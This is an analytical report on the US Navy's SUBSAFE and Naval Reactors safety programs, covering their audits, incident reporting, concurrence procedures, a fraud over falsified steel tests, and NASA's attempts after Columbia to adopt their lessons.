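In 1969 the Navy inspected USS Queenfish because it wanted to run the submarine for an extra year before its overhaul. In the briefing *SUBSAFE*, NASA safety official Lloyd (2006) called the results "surprisingly poor." They showed that SUBSAFE's controls were not robust enough. The program, then less than six years old, had concentrated its rules on getting work right in the shipyard, but parts had worn or corroded in service.

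The Navy responded with a set of maintenance cards for unrestricted operation. Each card tells the crew or the shipyard when and how to inspect an item, and what result is acceptable. If the inspections lapse, the Navy can stop the submarine from submerging until they are done or NAVSEA approves a waiver. The Navy learned the value of these inspections by looking at equipment that had not yet failed.

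Besides auditing individual submarines, NAVSEA audits the organizations that work on them. These functional audits cover shipyards, contractors, the fleet and NAVSEA headquarters. Auditors read procedures and watch work in progress. Leveson puts a typical team at 20 to 30 people, about 80 percent of them from other SUBSAFE facilities. An auditor from one yard can therefore see how another solved a problem and use the idea at their own.

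The auditors must tie each finding to a clear violation of a requirement or label it an "operational improvement." This keeps audits from becoming arguments about personal preference. It also makes audits better at catching violations of existing rules than at identifying missing ones, and a missing rule was the problem with Queenfish.

Shipyards share lessons from their problems quickly. NASA found that Portsmouth held about 140 formal critiques a year of non-nuclear problems, usually within a day or two of the problem. Each began with statements from the people involved, and the group kept asking why until it reached a cause. If the problem might affect another yard, Portsmouth had to send a preliminary report within 24 hours and a final one, with the root cause and preventive measures, within ten days.

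The yard could not use the results of a critique to discipline a worker, but it could punish someone for failing to report a mistake. The union agreement covered the critiques, which probably helped workers believe the promise that they would not be disciplined for what a critique found. The reports went to other Navy shipyards, so Portsmouth could pass on technical details without preparing a version for the public.

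### Three offices with different jobs

Unlike NR, SUBSAFE separates the technical authority from the office that checks compliance. The compliance office, which is responsible for submarine safety and quality assurance, administers the program and audits everyone else. A third office houses the program managers, who run the work and are responsible for its cost and schedule. Leveson reports that people in the program call this arrangement the "three-legged stool."

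The program manager, who has the strongest reason to finish on time, may choose only among designs that the technical authority has already accepted. When he presents a submarine for certification, representatives of the other two offices must be present and agree. Any of the three can stop the process until the problem is resolved.

The separation is less complete at the top. When NASA visited, Rear Admiral Phil Davis headed both the organization that bought new submarines and the directorate that supported submarines in service. The safety office reported through that directorate, so the auditors and the managers they audited had the same boss. NASA still judged the office independent, and the office could go past Davis to NAVSEA's commander. Even so, an admiral under pressure to deliver a submarine would have had some influence over the people checking it.

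The technical authority also needs enough engineers, and in the 1990s the Navy was losing them. Submarine production fell from five a year to one every two years. By 1998 about 750 engineers a year were leaving NAVSEA. NAVSEA got permission to hire above its normal staffing level so that experienced engineers could train new ones before retiring, and by 2002 it had hired 1,000 people, for a net gain of 300. In 2003 Sullivan told Congress that he was still worried about whether NAVSEA could properly support and oversee submarine work.

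### How much the safety record proves

The Navy usually summarizes SUBSAFE's record by saying that it lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years, and has never lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine. NAVSEA repeated the claim in April 2023, for the sixtieth anniversary of Thresher's loss.

The three-year average hides an earlier improvement, since only three of the 16 losses on Lloyd's list came after 1944. The overall pattern is clear enough even though his list has mistakes, such as showing a submarine called F-4 sinking in both 1915 and 1917. Leveson's list has 15 losses because it omits one of Lloyd's entries.

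| Period | Submarines lost outside combat | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1915–1944 | 13 | About one every 2.3 years |
| 1945–April 1963, including Thresher | 3 | About one every 6 years |
| June 1963–April 2023 | 1 (Scorpion) | One in 60 years |

The postwar rate is the fairer comparison. If it had continued, the Navy would have lost about ten more submarines by 2023. It lost one, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference.

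After Thresher, the Navy also revised its operating practices and crew training and went on replacing diesel submarines with nuclear ones, so the loss totals cannot separate SUBSAFE's effect from those of the other changes. The totals also give little information about near misses, because the Navy's headline figure includes submarines that sank but leaves out floods that crews survived.

USS Scorpion, the one submarine the Navy has lost since 1963, sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. Sullivan said this loss should not count against SUBSAFE because Scorpion was not SUBSAFE-certified and the evidence indicated that the program would not have prevented the sinking.

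Scorpion was due for a major overhaul in 1967, but Leveson writes that the Chief of Naval Operations allowed a shorter one and deferred the SUBSAFE inspections, so the submarine remained uncertified. The shipyard did not fit the central valve controls or the improved emergency blow system. The Navy was short of submarines during the Cold War and wanted Scorpion back at sea. SUBSAFE itself had added to the delay, because its stricter standards had made parts such as seawater piping scarce.

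Sullivan's second reason depends on knowing why Scorpion sank. Leveson thinks it most likely sank because one of its own torpedoes exploded in the torpedo room, which SUBSAFE would not have prevented. But NAVSEA's 2023 history attributes the loss to "unknown reasons." If the cause is unknown, nobody can be sure that the missing equipment made no difference.

If the Navy excludes Scorpion because of its probable cause, it should also sort the earlier losses by cause. USS Stickleback, for instance, sank in 1958 after colliding with another ship, and SUBSAFE does not prevent collisions.

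So the claim about certified submarines is accurate, but it makes the program look better than it is. Any assessment of whether the program protects the fleet should count Scorpion, because a safety rule that leaders can postpone when they need the ship has failed to protect that crew from the hazards it covers. Even with Scorpion included, the record since 1963 is much better than before. SUBSAFE probably prevented some losses, though no one can say how many.

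### The slackening of the 1980s

A long run without accidents can also make people careless. Leveson points out that such a run may reflect strong controls, or may only mean that the controls have weakened but not yet led to an accident. People then see less need for the precautions and relax them further.

In 1984 NAVSEA ordered an evaluation of the whole SUBSAFE program to find out whether people were still as disciplined as the rules required. The separate headquarters office for safety and quality assurance dates from September 1985, so for its first 22 years the program had audits but no such office to run them. The new office's auditors soon found discrepancies inside the SUBSAFE boundary. Components also failed often enough to raise doubts about the quality of the work.

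The Navy's chief engineer then appointed a group of senior people with experience in submarine design, construction and maintenance, who reviewed the program on site between 1986 and 1988. According to Sullivan, they found that past success had bred complacency, that people had begun to treat standards as goals, and that they were lax about keeping submarines in their approved configuration. The reviewers wanted disciplined compliance, and they wanted safety organizations with enough authority to resist outside pressure.

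The loss of Challenger in January 1986 and the explosion of a reactor at Chernobyl, in the Soviet Union, that April gave the review more force. NASA's timeline of SUBSAFE lists both as events that the Navy used to refocus the program. The Navy had no recent sinking of its own to point to, but it could use these accidents to show its staff what complacency might lead to. Challenger was especially useful because the investigation was public. By 2002 the Navy was teaching the case to its own people.

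To keep the loss of Thresher in mind, the Navy requires NAVSEA's submarine staff to take training every year. They watch a video about the loss and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, and their instructors remind them that people were dying as it happened.

The 1980s episode is evidence both for and against SUBSAFE. The program had decayed badly while its official record stayed perfect, so the record was a poor guide to its condition. But the Navy found the decay by checking how people worked, before it lost another submarine.

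### The falsified steel tests

In 1985, the year the Navy set up its safety office, Elaine Thomas, the director of metallurgy at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, began faking test results. The reviewers of the 1980s missed this, and she continued until 2017.

The foundry, which Bradken bought in 2008, was the Navy's leading supplier of high-yield steel castings for submarines. Contractors used its castings to build hulls, which are central to SUBSAFE certification. The Navy required strength and toughness tests to make sure the steel would not fail in events such as a collision. When castings failed these tests, Thomas changed the results, according to the Justice Department. AP's *Metallurgist Gets 2.5 Years for Faking Tests on Sub Parts* reports that she did this for about half the steel the foundry made for the Navy.

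Her false results looked just like OQE because each was a statement of fact about a product's quality, apparently based on a measurement. SUBSAFE's rule that undocumented work does not count gives no protection against a convincing false document. An auditor who followed a casting's records from the shipyard back to the foundry could have found every paper in place. To catch the fraud, someone had to compare the papers with the original results or retest the steel.

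The fraud continued through the 1986–88 review and NASA's visit in 2002, when NASA praised the several layers of quality checks that extended to the shipbuilder's suppliers. It came out in May 2017 because a foundry laboratory employee noticed altered test cards and other discrepancies, according to Castings SA's *Metallurgist admits submitting false test results for US Navy subs*. Prosecutors counted at least 240 falsified results and found no evidence that Bradken's management had known of the fraud before the employee's discovery.

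Bradken settled with the government in 2020, and Thomas pleaded guilty in 2021. In February 2022, a judge sentenced her to two and a half years in prison and a $50,000 fine. Fox News reported that the Navy spent $14 million and 50,000 engineering hours assessing the parts and the risk to its submarines.

There was no sign that any hull had failed, but years of normal service would not have revealed weak steel, because the tests concerned collisions and other extreme conditions that most submarines never meet. The War Zone's *Metallurgist Admits To Falsifying Navy Submarine Steel Strength Test Results* reported that some submarines needed additional repairs.

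Because prosecutors took this case to court, the public record is unusually complete about who changed the results, for how long, and how a colleague found out. The authorities did not disclose which submarines contained the steel. Another manufacturer can start retesting samples from its own suppliers without that information, but a sailor might reasonably want it.

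## What Naval Reactors told NASA about its safety practice

SUBSAFE's auditors look for proof that people followed the requirements. NR gave NASA a detailed account of an earlier stage, in which engineers set the requirements and revise them after something goes wrong. Most of this account is in NASA's second volume, and NR's head of reactor safety helped write the descriptive chapters and checked them. Bowman added to the account in his statement to the House committee that October.

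NASA described the procedures in general terms. It did not reproduce a real letter, dissent or event report, and it gave no figures on how often an engineer's objection had changed a decision. Readers can learn the rules in enough detail to copy them, but must rely mostly on NR's own account of how well people follow them.

### How a proposed change wins approval

In 2003 NR was responsible for 103 reactors, the same number as the whole US commercial power industry, and had a headquarters staff of about 380. The headquarters had only four levels: the director, section heads, group heads, and "cognizant engineers," each responsible for a particular part or system. Two laboratories, Bettis near Pittsburgh and Knolls near Schenectady, designed the plants. Contractors ran the laboratories for the government, and the 5,500 or so laboratory employees worked only for NR.

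Suppose an engineer at Knolls concludes that crews should inspect a certain pump more often. This example is hypothetical, but NASA described each of the steps that follow.

Knolls first has experts in every related discipline review the idea. Nobody there may ask headquarters in advance whether it would agree, because NR wants the laboratory to reach its own technical judgment. If someone at Knolls disagrees with the recommendation, the letter must include that opinion and explain why the laboratory did not follow it. A disagreement about reactor safety must also go to the laboratory's general manager. The author then sends the letter to headquarters and to interested people at Knolls and the other main contractors.

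The contracts probably help keep this advice honest. NR pays its main contractors their costs plus a fixed fee, with no bonuses, so Knolls earns nothing extra by recommending the quickest option.

At headquarters, the cognizant engineer for the pump asks several sections for comments, often goes back to the laboratory with questions, and then writes a reply approving the change, approving it with comments or turning it down. NR expects this letter to be the engineer's best answer before anyone else sees it.

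The engineer then "tissues" the letter, NR's word for circulating it inside headquarters for agreement, and lists who must concur and who only receives a copy. The pump letter would probably go to the components and fluid systems sections and to the project officer for the affected ships, and perhaps to the materials and reactor safety sections. NR makes these responsibilities overlap on purpose, so that people with different concerns look at the same problem. Anyone who receives only a copy can say that they or someone else should be on the concurrence list, and project officers have a particular duty to notice who is missing.

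Each reviewer must judge whether the action is satisfactory in their own discipline and whether it is suitable overall. A materials engineer who is happy with the metallurgy therefore can't sign if the new inspection seems likely to damage the pump's seals.

Meanwhile, a pink copy goes to the director. Bowman said NR's directors had, since July 1949, received a copy of every recommended action. If the director questions a letter, it goes on hold until the author, usually with the section head, has cleared it with him. He can also add reviewers from other disciplines. Because he sees the letter when it is first written, he can step in before his staff have settled on an answer.

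No director could read everything with equal care, and NASA did not report how many letters Bowman held. Some of the benefit may come from each author knowing that the admiral might read the letter.

If two engineers can't agree on a technical question, their section heads try to settle it. If that fails, whoever objects writes a dissent, and the staff take both the dissent and the proposed action to the director, who either decides or orders more analysis. Bowman, then the director, told Congress that he gave the minority view the same weight as the consensus and that nobody feared reprisal for disagreeing. His testimony is not the best evidence of whether junior staff were afraid of him, but a later reviewer can at least check the written dissents.

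NR also worries when everyone agrees. Bowman said he felt uncomfortable when he heard no differing opinions on an important decision, and NR expects managers to examine a proposal critically even if nobody has objected. Rickover wanted the arguments on paper because weaknesses that people overlook in conversation become obvious in writing.

The crew who will carry out the inspections also have a say. If a change would substantially affect how operators work, a headquarters section that includes officers recently returned from the fleet must concur. NR may also have a ship try the new procedure under controlled conditions. If the letter changes much during review, the author must go back to those who have already concurred or circulate it again with a new pink copy. After headquarters has decided, it still expects the laboratories and shipyards to speak up if they see a technical problem with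 the decision.

In 2003 NR did all of this by letter and did not allow anyone to take action by email. Staff could exchange official information by telephone if they wrote it down afterwards. A separate process for urgent equipment problems did not require a technical letter, but it still required a written record and all the usual reviews.

The system takes a lot of skilled people's time, and one determined engineer can send a small question to a four-star admiral. Bowman accepted this because he wanted to solve problems while they were small. For every issue, however minor, his staff were to ask how they knew the facts, who else knew, which other ships it could affect and what was the worst that could happen. They were also to work out which answers were technically acceptable before considering which of those fit the budget and schedule.

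### Reporting small problems

The incident reports that GAO sampled at NR's prototypes belong to a system that also covers the fleet. Even an administrative slip or a mistake in training can lead to a report. The ship describes the event and proposes a way to prevent it from happening again, and headquarters engineers examine the proposal closely. NR also sends the report to other organizations in the program so that they can act before they have the same problem.

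By 1991 the prototypes alone had produced about 12,000 of these reports. NASA listed blown fuses, loose wires and procedural errors during training as typical subjects.

NR pictures its problems as a triangle, with a reactor accident at the point and a large number of minor faults at the base. It borrowed the idea from H. W. Heinrich, who wrote a well-known book on industrial accidents. NR sorts the problems into three orders:

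- First-order problems are incidents. The ship's commanding officer or the head of the facility must write a report that goes straight to NR's director, and headquarters takes part in every case.
- Second-order problems are near misses. They usually get a formal management review, and headquarters takes part in some of them.
- Third-order problems are deficiencies, the small faults at the base. The director can still choose to get involved.

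Some events are too minor for a formal report to headquarters, but the ship or site must still review them and decide what to correct. NR and the Nuclear Propulsion Examining Board, which inspects ships' crews, later read these reviews to judge how well a crew finds its own mistakes.

NR teaches the same attitude to officers who are about to take command. One instructor talks about megacuries, the huge quantities of radioactivity in a reactor. A second then talks about picocuries, which are 10<sup>18</sup> times smaller, and explains how small problems grow if nobody controls them. For this reason, NR treats radioactive contamination on someone's skin as a significant event.

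Fixing the small problems at the bottom of the triangle prevents a large one only if they share a cause. A crew could become very good at avoiding skin contamination without learning anything about a flaw in the reactor's design. NR partly addresses this by requiring several safety analyses of each design from different groups.

For each reported event, the ship chooses one or more of four categories of cause: procedures, material, personnel and design. It then has to look for the specific root cause. If a pump seized, the causes might be material (a worn-out bearing) and procedures (instructions that allowed too long between inspections), and the ship would have to correct both. Naval Reactors expects most events to have several causes, since a single fault seldom causes trouble in a plant with many layers of protection.

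The categories reveal nothing about a reactor, so any organization can use them. They are also rather coarse, and none of the four is for management. If a crew skipped a check because their superiors were pressing them to sail, the ship would have to record the cause as personnel or procedures. The pressure would appear only if someone mentioned it in the detailed explanation.

The site looks for the causes by quickly holding a critique, like the ones Portsmouth holds for non-nuclear work, to establish the facts and short-term fixes. After the most serious events, senior managers usually hold a second meeting to discuss root causes and lasting changes, and decide how to check whether the changes have worked.

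Naval Reactors assigns the corrective action, tracks whether people have applied it, and then evaluates whether it worked. The evaluation is easy to leave out, and many organizations close a problem once someone has finished the assigned task, such as rewriting a procedure.

NR also gives sites a reason to be frank. Before headquarters evaluates a site, the site must write an assessment of its own weaknesses, and the local NR office writes a separate one. The headquarters team compares both with what it finds and criticizes the site if its self-assessment missed a problem. For shipyards and training sites, about 20 senior people from headquarters conduct a broad evaluation every two years. The engineers responsible for the requirements go with them and see firsthand whether those requirements work in practice.

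### How a lesson becomes a requirement

A report about the pump can help other ships within days, but NR also wants the lesson to reach the designers of future plants. It therefore adds the lesson to its technical specifications, which the next design starts from.

For a new plant, NR headquarters first writes the main functional requirements, such as which pumps and valves need a backup. It sends them to both laboratories and picks one to lead the design. The other leads the work on some components and independently reviews the rest. NR combines the best ideas from both and approves the result. By 2003, NR had produced 27 plant designs and put them into 210 ships.

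Designers must also keep to an existing design or procedure unless they can identify a clear benefit from changing it. A new pump might be better in some respects, but the fleet's experience with the old one would not fully apply to it.

NR learns some lessons from reactors outside its program. Its contractors receive Nuclear Regulatory Commission bulletins that warn about faulty commercial components. If a naval plant uses the same component, NR has it fixed or replaced.

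NASA used Three Mile Island to explain how NR designs its alarms. More than 50 of the plant's roughly 800 alarms were already active before the accident, and another 100 went off when it began. Operators could hardly tell which ones mattered. NR strictly limits the alarms on a naval plant to those that need a response from an operator, and its plants do not routinely run with uncorrected alarms. The crew must tell the commanding officer about any unexpected alarm they can't clear. This is useful advice that NR could give without naming any system on a submarine.

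NR also encourages engineers to write "Why?" documents, which record the reasons for their technical decisions. Without one, a later engineer might remove a requirement because nobody remembered what it was for. One laboratory was planning to videotape lectures by experts close to retirement. NR had also begun to name "process sponsors," experienced specialists in subjects such as brazing, welding and software control, whom anyone in the program could consult.

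NASA had a database of lessons, and a recent policy required program managers to consult it at certain milestones. NASA acknowledged that the system could be improved. A manager can read a database entry without acting on it, but once NR has written a lesson into a specification, an engineer needs formal approval to ignore it.

### People and training

NR's paperwork would be of little use if the people signing the letters did not understand them. All of its managers had technical training, even the director of public communications. Three senior staff and then NR's director interviewed each candidate for an engineering job at headquarters. Those he accepted committed to five years, after which NR invited the best to stay as naval officers or civilians.

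Bowman described new engineers' first two years or so in the program. They took an introductory course and spent two weeks at a working training reactor. They then studied graduate-level nuclear engineering at a laboratory for six months and spent three weeks in a shipyard. Back at headquarters, they attended seminars for another six months. Many stayed for their whole careers, and Bowman's section heads averaged more than 25 years in the program. An engineer who helped design a component could easily be responsible for it years later, when the first units began to wear out.

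The fleet's schools trained about 3,000 students a year, and by 2003 more than 107,000 sailors had qualified to operate the plants. Operators had to requalify every two years with a written examination and sometimes an oral one. The examining board visited each ship every year for two or three days, tested the engineering department and watched the crew run emergency drills.

NASA counted 25 section heads at headquarters who reported to the director, or about 40 people including the field offices and main contractors. In October, Bowman put the total at about 50. The heads of the field offices and the contractors spoke to the director privately at least every two weeks. Commanding officers wrote to him every quarter, or every month while their ships were in maintenance.

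Letting people report privately to the top can easily cause trouble, because they can go behind their colleagues' backs. NR reduced this risk by requiring anyone who wrote a regular letter from a field office or contractor to discuss its subject with the responsible staff at headquarters.

No one can closely supervise 50 people, so the arrangement seems to have served mainly to keep Bowman informed. According to a press release about the hearing, published on SpaceRef as *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization*, he described himself as the program's chief safety officer as well as its director, and said he learned of safety issues as they happened.

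### The Challenger seminar

Since 1996 the Knolls laboratory had taught a three-hour seminar called "The Challenger Accident Re-Examined." It drew partly on Diane Vaughan's book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a study of how NASA came to accept a growing risk. On 15 May 2003, three and a half months after the loss of Columbia, Knolls gave the seminar for the 143rd time, at the Washington Navy Yard. More than 5,000 people in the naval program had taken it.

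This time NASA managers attended. NASA counted 15 senior managers besides the benchmarking team, but Sullivan later put the number at 45. Charlie Thompson, a materials engineer from Knolls, explained how the O-ring had failed and described the events that led to the launch. Mike Quinn, the laboratory's general manager, then led a discussion. The lesson of the seminar was that managers have to look for minority opinions, because the people who hold them may not come forward.

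Bowman and Quinn stressed that they had not changed the seminar because of Columbia or for NASA's benefit, so the visitors saw what NR taught its own staff about NASA's mistakes.

The seminar offered NASA's managers safety training that their own agency did not. NASA's team wrote that the agency had no formal, recurring requirement to train all its program and project managers in system safety and safety-critical decisions. The team suggested that NASA create such training and include Challenger and USS Thresher as case studies.

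The attendance figures show that NR took the subject seriously for years, but not whether anyone who attended the seminar later raised an objection they would otherwise have kept to themselves.

### Two Navy models of safety authority

NR and SUBSAFE both insist on strict requirements and written evidence, but they disagree about who should be able to stop a decision on safety grounds.

NR's safety specialists work in the Reactor Safety and Analysis section, one of 25 sections at headquarters. When a letter affects safety, the section either concurs or receives a copy. Like any section, it can write a dissent, but it has no special veto. The engineer who wrote the letter and everyone who signs it remain responsible for safety. The laboratories' safety committees work similarly. They comment on proposals but don't approve or reject them, and the general manager settles any disagreement.

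Bowman called this "mainstreaming." When he was the Navy's personnel chief, he startled a gathering at a military institute for equal opportunity by saying he planned to put them out of their jobs. He meant that in a good organization, managers would do the right thing without specialists to remind them.

SUBSAFE relies less on that and lets any of its three separate offices stop a submarine's certification. NASA compared how the shuttle program and the Navy resolved technical issues, including safety issues.

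| | Space shuttle | Naval Reactors | Navy submarine programs outside the reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The program manager, after consulting project managers and engineers | The head of the lead technical section, after consulting other sections, project officers and laboratories | The program manager, who may choose only among options that the technical authority accepts |
| Who else must agree | Nobody; directors of engineering, safety and other functions advise | Every section involved must agree or write a dissent | The ship design manager, who represents the Navy's chief engineer |
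| Where a dispute goes | The head of a NASA center, or senior spaceflight or safety officials at headquarters | NR's director | An assistant secretary of the Navy for new submarines, or NAVSEA's commander for overhauls |

NASA concluded that the shuttle program's organization was more like NR's than like SUBSAFE's. NR and the shuttle program each settled most technical issues within a single chain of command, while a submarine program manager had to get approval from a chief engineer outside his own chain.

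On a scale of independence from 0 to 5, NASA put the SUBSAFE safety office at 3 and the head of NR's safety section, who shares a boss with the project officers, at 2. Still, the House committee's charter for its October hearing after Columbia, which SpaceRef published, listed both NR and SUBSAFE among organizations "with independent safety programs."

According to a transcript on a Department of Energy site, the hosts of another meeting asked a Navy speaker to talk about NAVSEA's oversight. He distinguished between the two programs that NASA had studied and said he would cover only one.

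The confusion matters because "copy the Navy" can lead to opposite reforms. An agency that wants to keep its safety office weak can point out that NR's safety office has no veto. If the agency copies only NR's organization chart, it may end up with a structure close to the one the shuttle program had when Columbia was lost.

The chart doesn't show who makes the decision. The shuttle's program manager was responsible for cost and schedule and also had the final say on technical questions within the program. At NR, a technical section takes the lead, every section involved can force the issue up to the director, and the director is an engineer-officer who serves an eight-year term. This arrangement depends heavily on that one person. If he became careless, people inside the program could object in writing, but none of them could overrule him.

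An agency that prefers SUBSAFE's separate offices has to find enough good engineers to staff them, which NAVSEA struggled to do in the 1990s. It may also lose some of what NR values. NASA's team warned that each additional person with an independent veto seems to reduce the project manager's authority, and therefore his accountability, and pushes responsibility for safety higher up the organization. The team also noted that reviewers tend to know less about a program's current details the further they are from it.

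The team described three ways to run a decision meeting. At a "long table," the project manager decides and others can appeal. At a "round table," which is close to NR's practice, anyone can refuse to concur and send the question to a higher level. In a "triangle," three managers must agree. NASA's team suggested that the agency might use a triangle for certain decisions, such as waivers and critical design choices. The project manager would share authority with an independent engineer and an independent safety official, an arrangement much closer to SUBSAFE. NR's representative signed the volume to confirm that its facts and comparisons were accurate, but the suggestions were NASA's alone.

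The Navy's record does not show which model is safer, because the two programs protect the same submarines from different hazards and neither has tried the other's model on the hazards it handles.

### Requirements, goals and waivers

Both Navy programs tried to write the minimum set of requirements that would make operations safe, made sure that people could meet them, and then demanded compliance. NASA set requirements that it knew its designers often could not meet, which it called "requirement goals." When part of the shuttle fell short, the program manager signed a waiver that recorded the departure and the reasons for accepting the remaining risk.

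NASA's approach can work if people study every waiver carefully, and a difficult goal may push engineers toward a better design. But the more waivers a program issues, the harder it is to notice a dangerous one. When nearly everything complies, a waiver request is unusual enough to get people's attention. Sullivan told Congress that NAVSEA treated departures from its requirements as exceptions.

One weakness of the Navy's rule that requirements must be achievable is that someone can make the work easier by setting a lower requirement, and full compliance with a poor requirement proves very little. Firm requirements can also soften even if nobody rewrites them, as SUBSAFE's reviewers found in the 1980s. NASA's team suggested that future spaceflight programs consider setting achievable requirements from the start, by comparing designs and requirements before fixing either.

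### Where the comparison breaks down

NASA's team thought the shuttle, submarines and naval reactors were comparable in complexity and the consequences of failure. They differed a good deal in how quickly a failure could become a disaster. A naval reactor has large safety margins and responds slowly, so a fault is very unlikely to cause major damage at once, and operators have time to notice it and back each other up. On the shuttle or a flooding submarine, one failure can lead to another before anyone can intervene.

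In this respect the shuttle was more like the part of the submarine that SUBSAFE protects, even though the shuttle program was organized more like NR. An agency choosing between the models should probably give the hazard more weight than organizational similarity. If a crew will have only seconds to react, the checks have to catch the fault before departure, which strengthens the case for letting an independent office stop the launch.

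The shuttle program also had far less operating experience to learn from. NR's specifications drew on more than 5,400 reactor-years of operation, and it had enough plants in service that a hidden defect could appear on one ship in time for NR to fix it on the others. It bought from only 30 to 35 critical suppliers, many of which depended on the Navy for much of their business. A newer program could adopt NR's event reports and concurrence letters within months, but it would need years of operation to learn a comparable amount from them.

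Bowman said he was not an expert on spacecraft or NASA's organization and was not qualified to suggest changes, but he thought the committee might draw some useful conclusions from what he had described.

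## 2003–2026: What NASA and other agencies did with the lessons

In August 2003, a month after NASA published its volume on NR, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) recommended that NASA reorganize and offered both Navy programs as models. The exchange with the Navy had been a voluntary study, but after the board's report NASA had to show Congress what it would change.

### What the Columbia investigators took from the Navy

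Columbia broke up because a piece of insulating foam came off its fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and damaged the leading edge of the left wing. During reentry, superheated air entered the wing and melted its structure. The CAIB gave equal weight to the organizational causes. According to its summary, reprinted in the House Science Committee's *The Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report* (2004), NASA relied on past success instead of testing, stifled professional disagreement, and let an informal chain of command develop outside its own rules.

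The shuttle's design requirements did not allow any foam to strike its delicate thermal insulation. Foam struck it anyway, and NASA used waivers to keep flying the shuttle without fixing the problem. The program had more than 3,000 waivers by 2003, according to the House Science Committee's *NASA's Response to the Columbia Report* (2004), the record of a September hearing. More than a third of them had gone unreviewed for over ten years.

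NASA headquarters set safety policy, but program managers were responsible for safety and could organize the work as they saw fit. Harold Gehman, the retired admiral who chaired the CAIB, told Congress in May 2003 that the safety organization was perfect on paper, but that "you don't find any 'there' there" (Los Angeles Times, 2003). The organization had too few people to have much influence, and some engineering specialists were perhaps too close to the shuttle program to judge it independently.

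The CAIB cited NR, SUBSAFE and the Aerospace Corporation, a company that independently checks Air Force space launches. *NASA's Organizational and Management Challenges in the Wake of the Columbia Disaster* (2003), the House Science Committee's charter for a hearing that October, says that in all three cases, engineers who did not operate the ships or rockets controlled the technical requirements and decided whether to waive them. The charter also praises NR for airing minority opinions, planning for the worst case and training its people repeatedly, and SUBSAFE for having clear, achievable requirements that it rarely waived.

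The CAIB's main organizational recommendation was an independent technical authority responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and every waiver to them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or program cost. The CAIB also wanted an independent safety organization with authority over safety oversight at every level. The board left NASA to work out the details.

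NR would not have met that standard, because its director was responsible for the program's budget and schedule as well as its engineering. Nobody inside NR is independent of the director, although NR itself is independent of the fleet that uses its reactors. The CAIB's proposal is much closer to SUBSAFE's division of authority, so NASA was to copy SUBSAFE's structure and, if it could, NR's habits.

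The committee's charter also makes both Navy programs sound better protected from budget pressure than they were. It describes SUBSAFE as relatively immune, although in the late 1990s NAVSEA was losing engineers it needed. NR's deputy director, Thomas Beckett, told another panel around the same time that NR, like everyone else, was under pressure to do more with less.

### What Congress wanted from the Navy

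The House Science Committee held its hearing on the models on 29 October 2003. In *Rep. Boehert Opening Statement at Hearing on NASA's Organizational and Management Challenges*, the committee's chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, said that the commission on the Challenger accident and a later review of the shuttle had already given NASA similar recommendations, which "apparently fell on deaf ears."

NASA had tried to comply after Challenger, but GAO concluded in 1990 that the agency still lacked an independent and effective safety organization. Reviewers asked for one again in 1999, and in 2002 a task force wanted a safety office that could halt launch preparations. The committee therefore had good reason to examine NASA's next plan closely, and its members wanted to know what a working safety organization looked like.

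They sent the witnesses four questions in advance:

- What makes a safety program independent?
- How can it be effective without preventing the rest of the organization from doing its job?
- How can an organization have a separate safety program without everyone else leaving safety to it?
- How can people dissent without making the review go on forever?

The witnesses gave different answers. Ray Johnson of the Aerospace Corporation said his company was completely separate from the Air Force programs it checked, but shared their goals and worked closely with them. Deborah Grubbe, who directed safety at the chemical company DuPont, stressed training and rewards for people who reported problems. Sullivan worried most about complacency.

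Bowman addressed the third question most directly. He did not want a separate department to be responsible for safety, and he quoted Rickover's view that a person who delegates responsibility still has all of it. Rickover argued that if nobody can point to the person responsible when something goes wrong, then nobody was ever really responsible. This is a good reason to make managers answer for safety, but it helps an agency less if its managers already do and have come to accept too much risk, which was the CAIB's complaint about the shuttle program.

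Bowman would not recommend changes to NASA, saying he lacked the expertise, though he had read the CAIB's final report and could presumably have commented on its proposals. He also shared Rickover's view that the parts of a successful program depend on one another, so he had reason not to single out one part for NASA to adopt.

His caution meant that the people who understood the Navy's methods best left NASA to adapt them, even though the agency's judgment was in doubt. The CAIB had not designed a new organization either, and Boehlert acknowledged that NASA would have to adapt any model it chose.

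Gehman was more willing to say what NASA needed. Top managers had recently stepped into a NASA dispute over whether to send a crew to the International Space Station, and he told the committee that "the system did not take care of this problem itself." According to the press release that SpaceRef published, Gehman doubted that anyone could rely on managers to step in a year or 18 months later, when cost and schedule pressures had returned. He wanted a regular process that would bring out such problems without senior managers' help.

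On the same day, Allen Li of GAO testified to a Senate subcommittee about the space station. GAO's *Shuttle Fleet's Safe Return to Flight Is Key to Space Station Progress* (2003) recounts the CAIB's finding that NASA had reduced some structural inspection requirements and deferred others to keep to its launch schedule. Li thought changing the culture could be NASA's greatest challenge. He suggested that Congress assess the attempt by looking at NASA's principles and direction, its workforce, its performance targets, and how well it monitored the results. Good results on these would not show whether engineers felt able to stop a launch.

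### NASA's first attempts

NASA started reorganizing before the CAIB finished its report. In July 2003 it created the NASA Engineering and Safety Center at its Langley site in Virginia to review parts of programs independently. NASA first said the center was consistent with the CAIB's recommendations, then withdrew the claim after the CAIB publicly disagreed. Gehman testified that the center by itself did not meet the recommendations.

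The center could give a program manager a useful second opinion. But the CAIB wanted someone outside the program to control the requirements, so that the manager could not waive one without that person's approval.

In a plan published on 8 September, NASA accepted all the CAIB's recommendations but said almost nothing about the technical authority, which officials were still working out. NASA went further than the CAIB had asked by promising to review all the shuttle's waivers before the next flight, and it gave the shuttle program until January to do it. The program would have to review more than 20 waivers a day, including weekends. It would also be judging waivers it had issued itself, and the CAIB doubted that it would be strict enough.

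O'Keefe also had to decide how much power to give outsiders. After Challenger, a National Academy of Sciences team could reject NASA's technical changes, and it rejected the first two designs for repairing the failed joint. The Academy offered similar help in 2003, but NASA apparently refused. O'Keefe instead appointed a task group under two former astronauts, Thomas Stafford and Richard Covey, which could report publicly on NASA's progress but apparently could not overrule the agency.

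He did not want anyone outside NASA to sign off on the next launch, because he feared this would blur the message that NASA's own managers were accountable for safety. Rickover made a similar argument about responsibility. But NR backed undivided responsibility with strong internal checks, which NASA was still trying to build.

By the October hearing, Bryan O'Connor, NASA's head of safety, had circulated a paper with his ideas for the reorganization. Boehlert said the ideas then going around fell "significantly short of the mark," and Nick Smith, who chaired the research subcommittee, feared that NASA was planning to return to business as usual.

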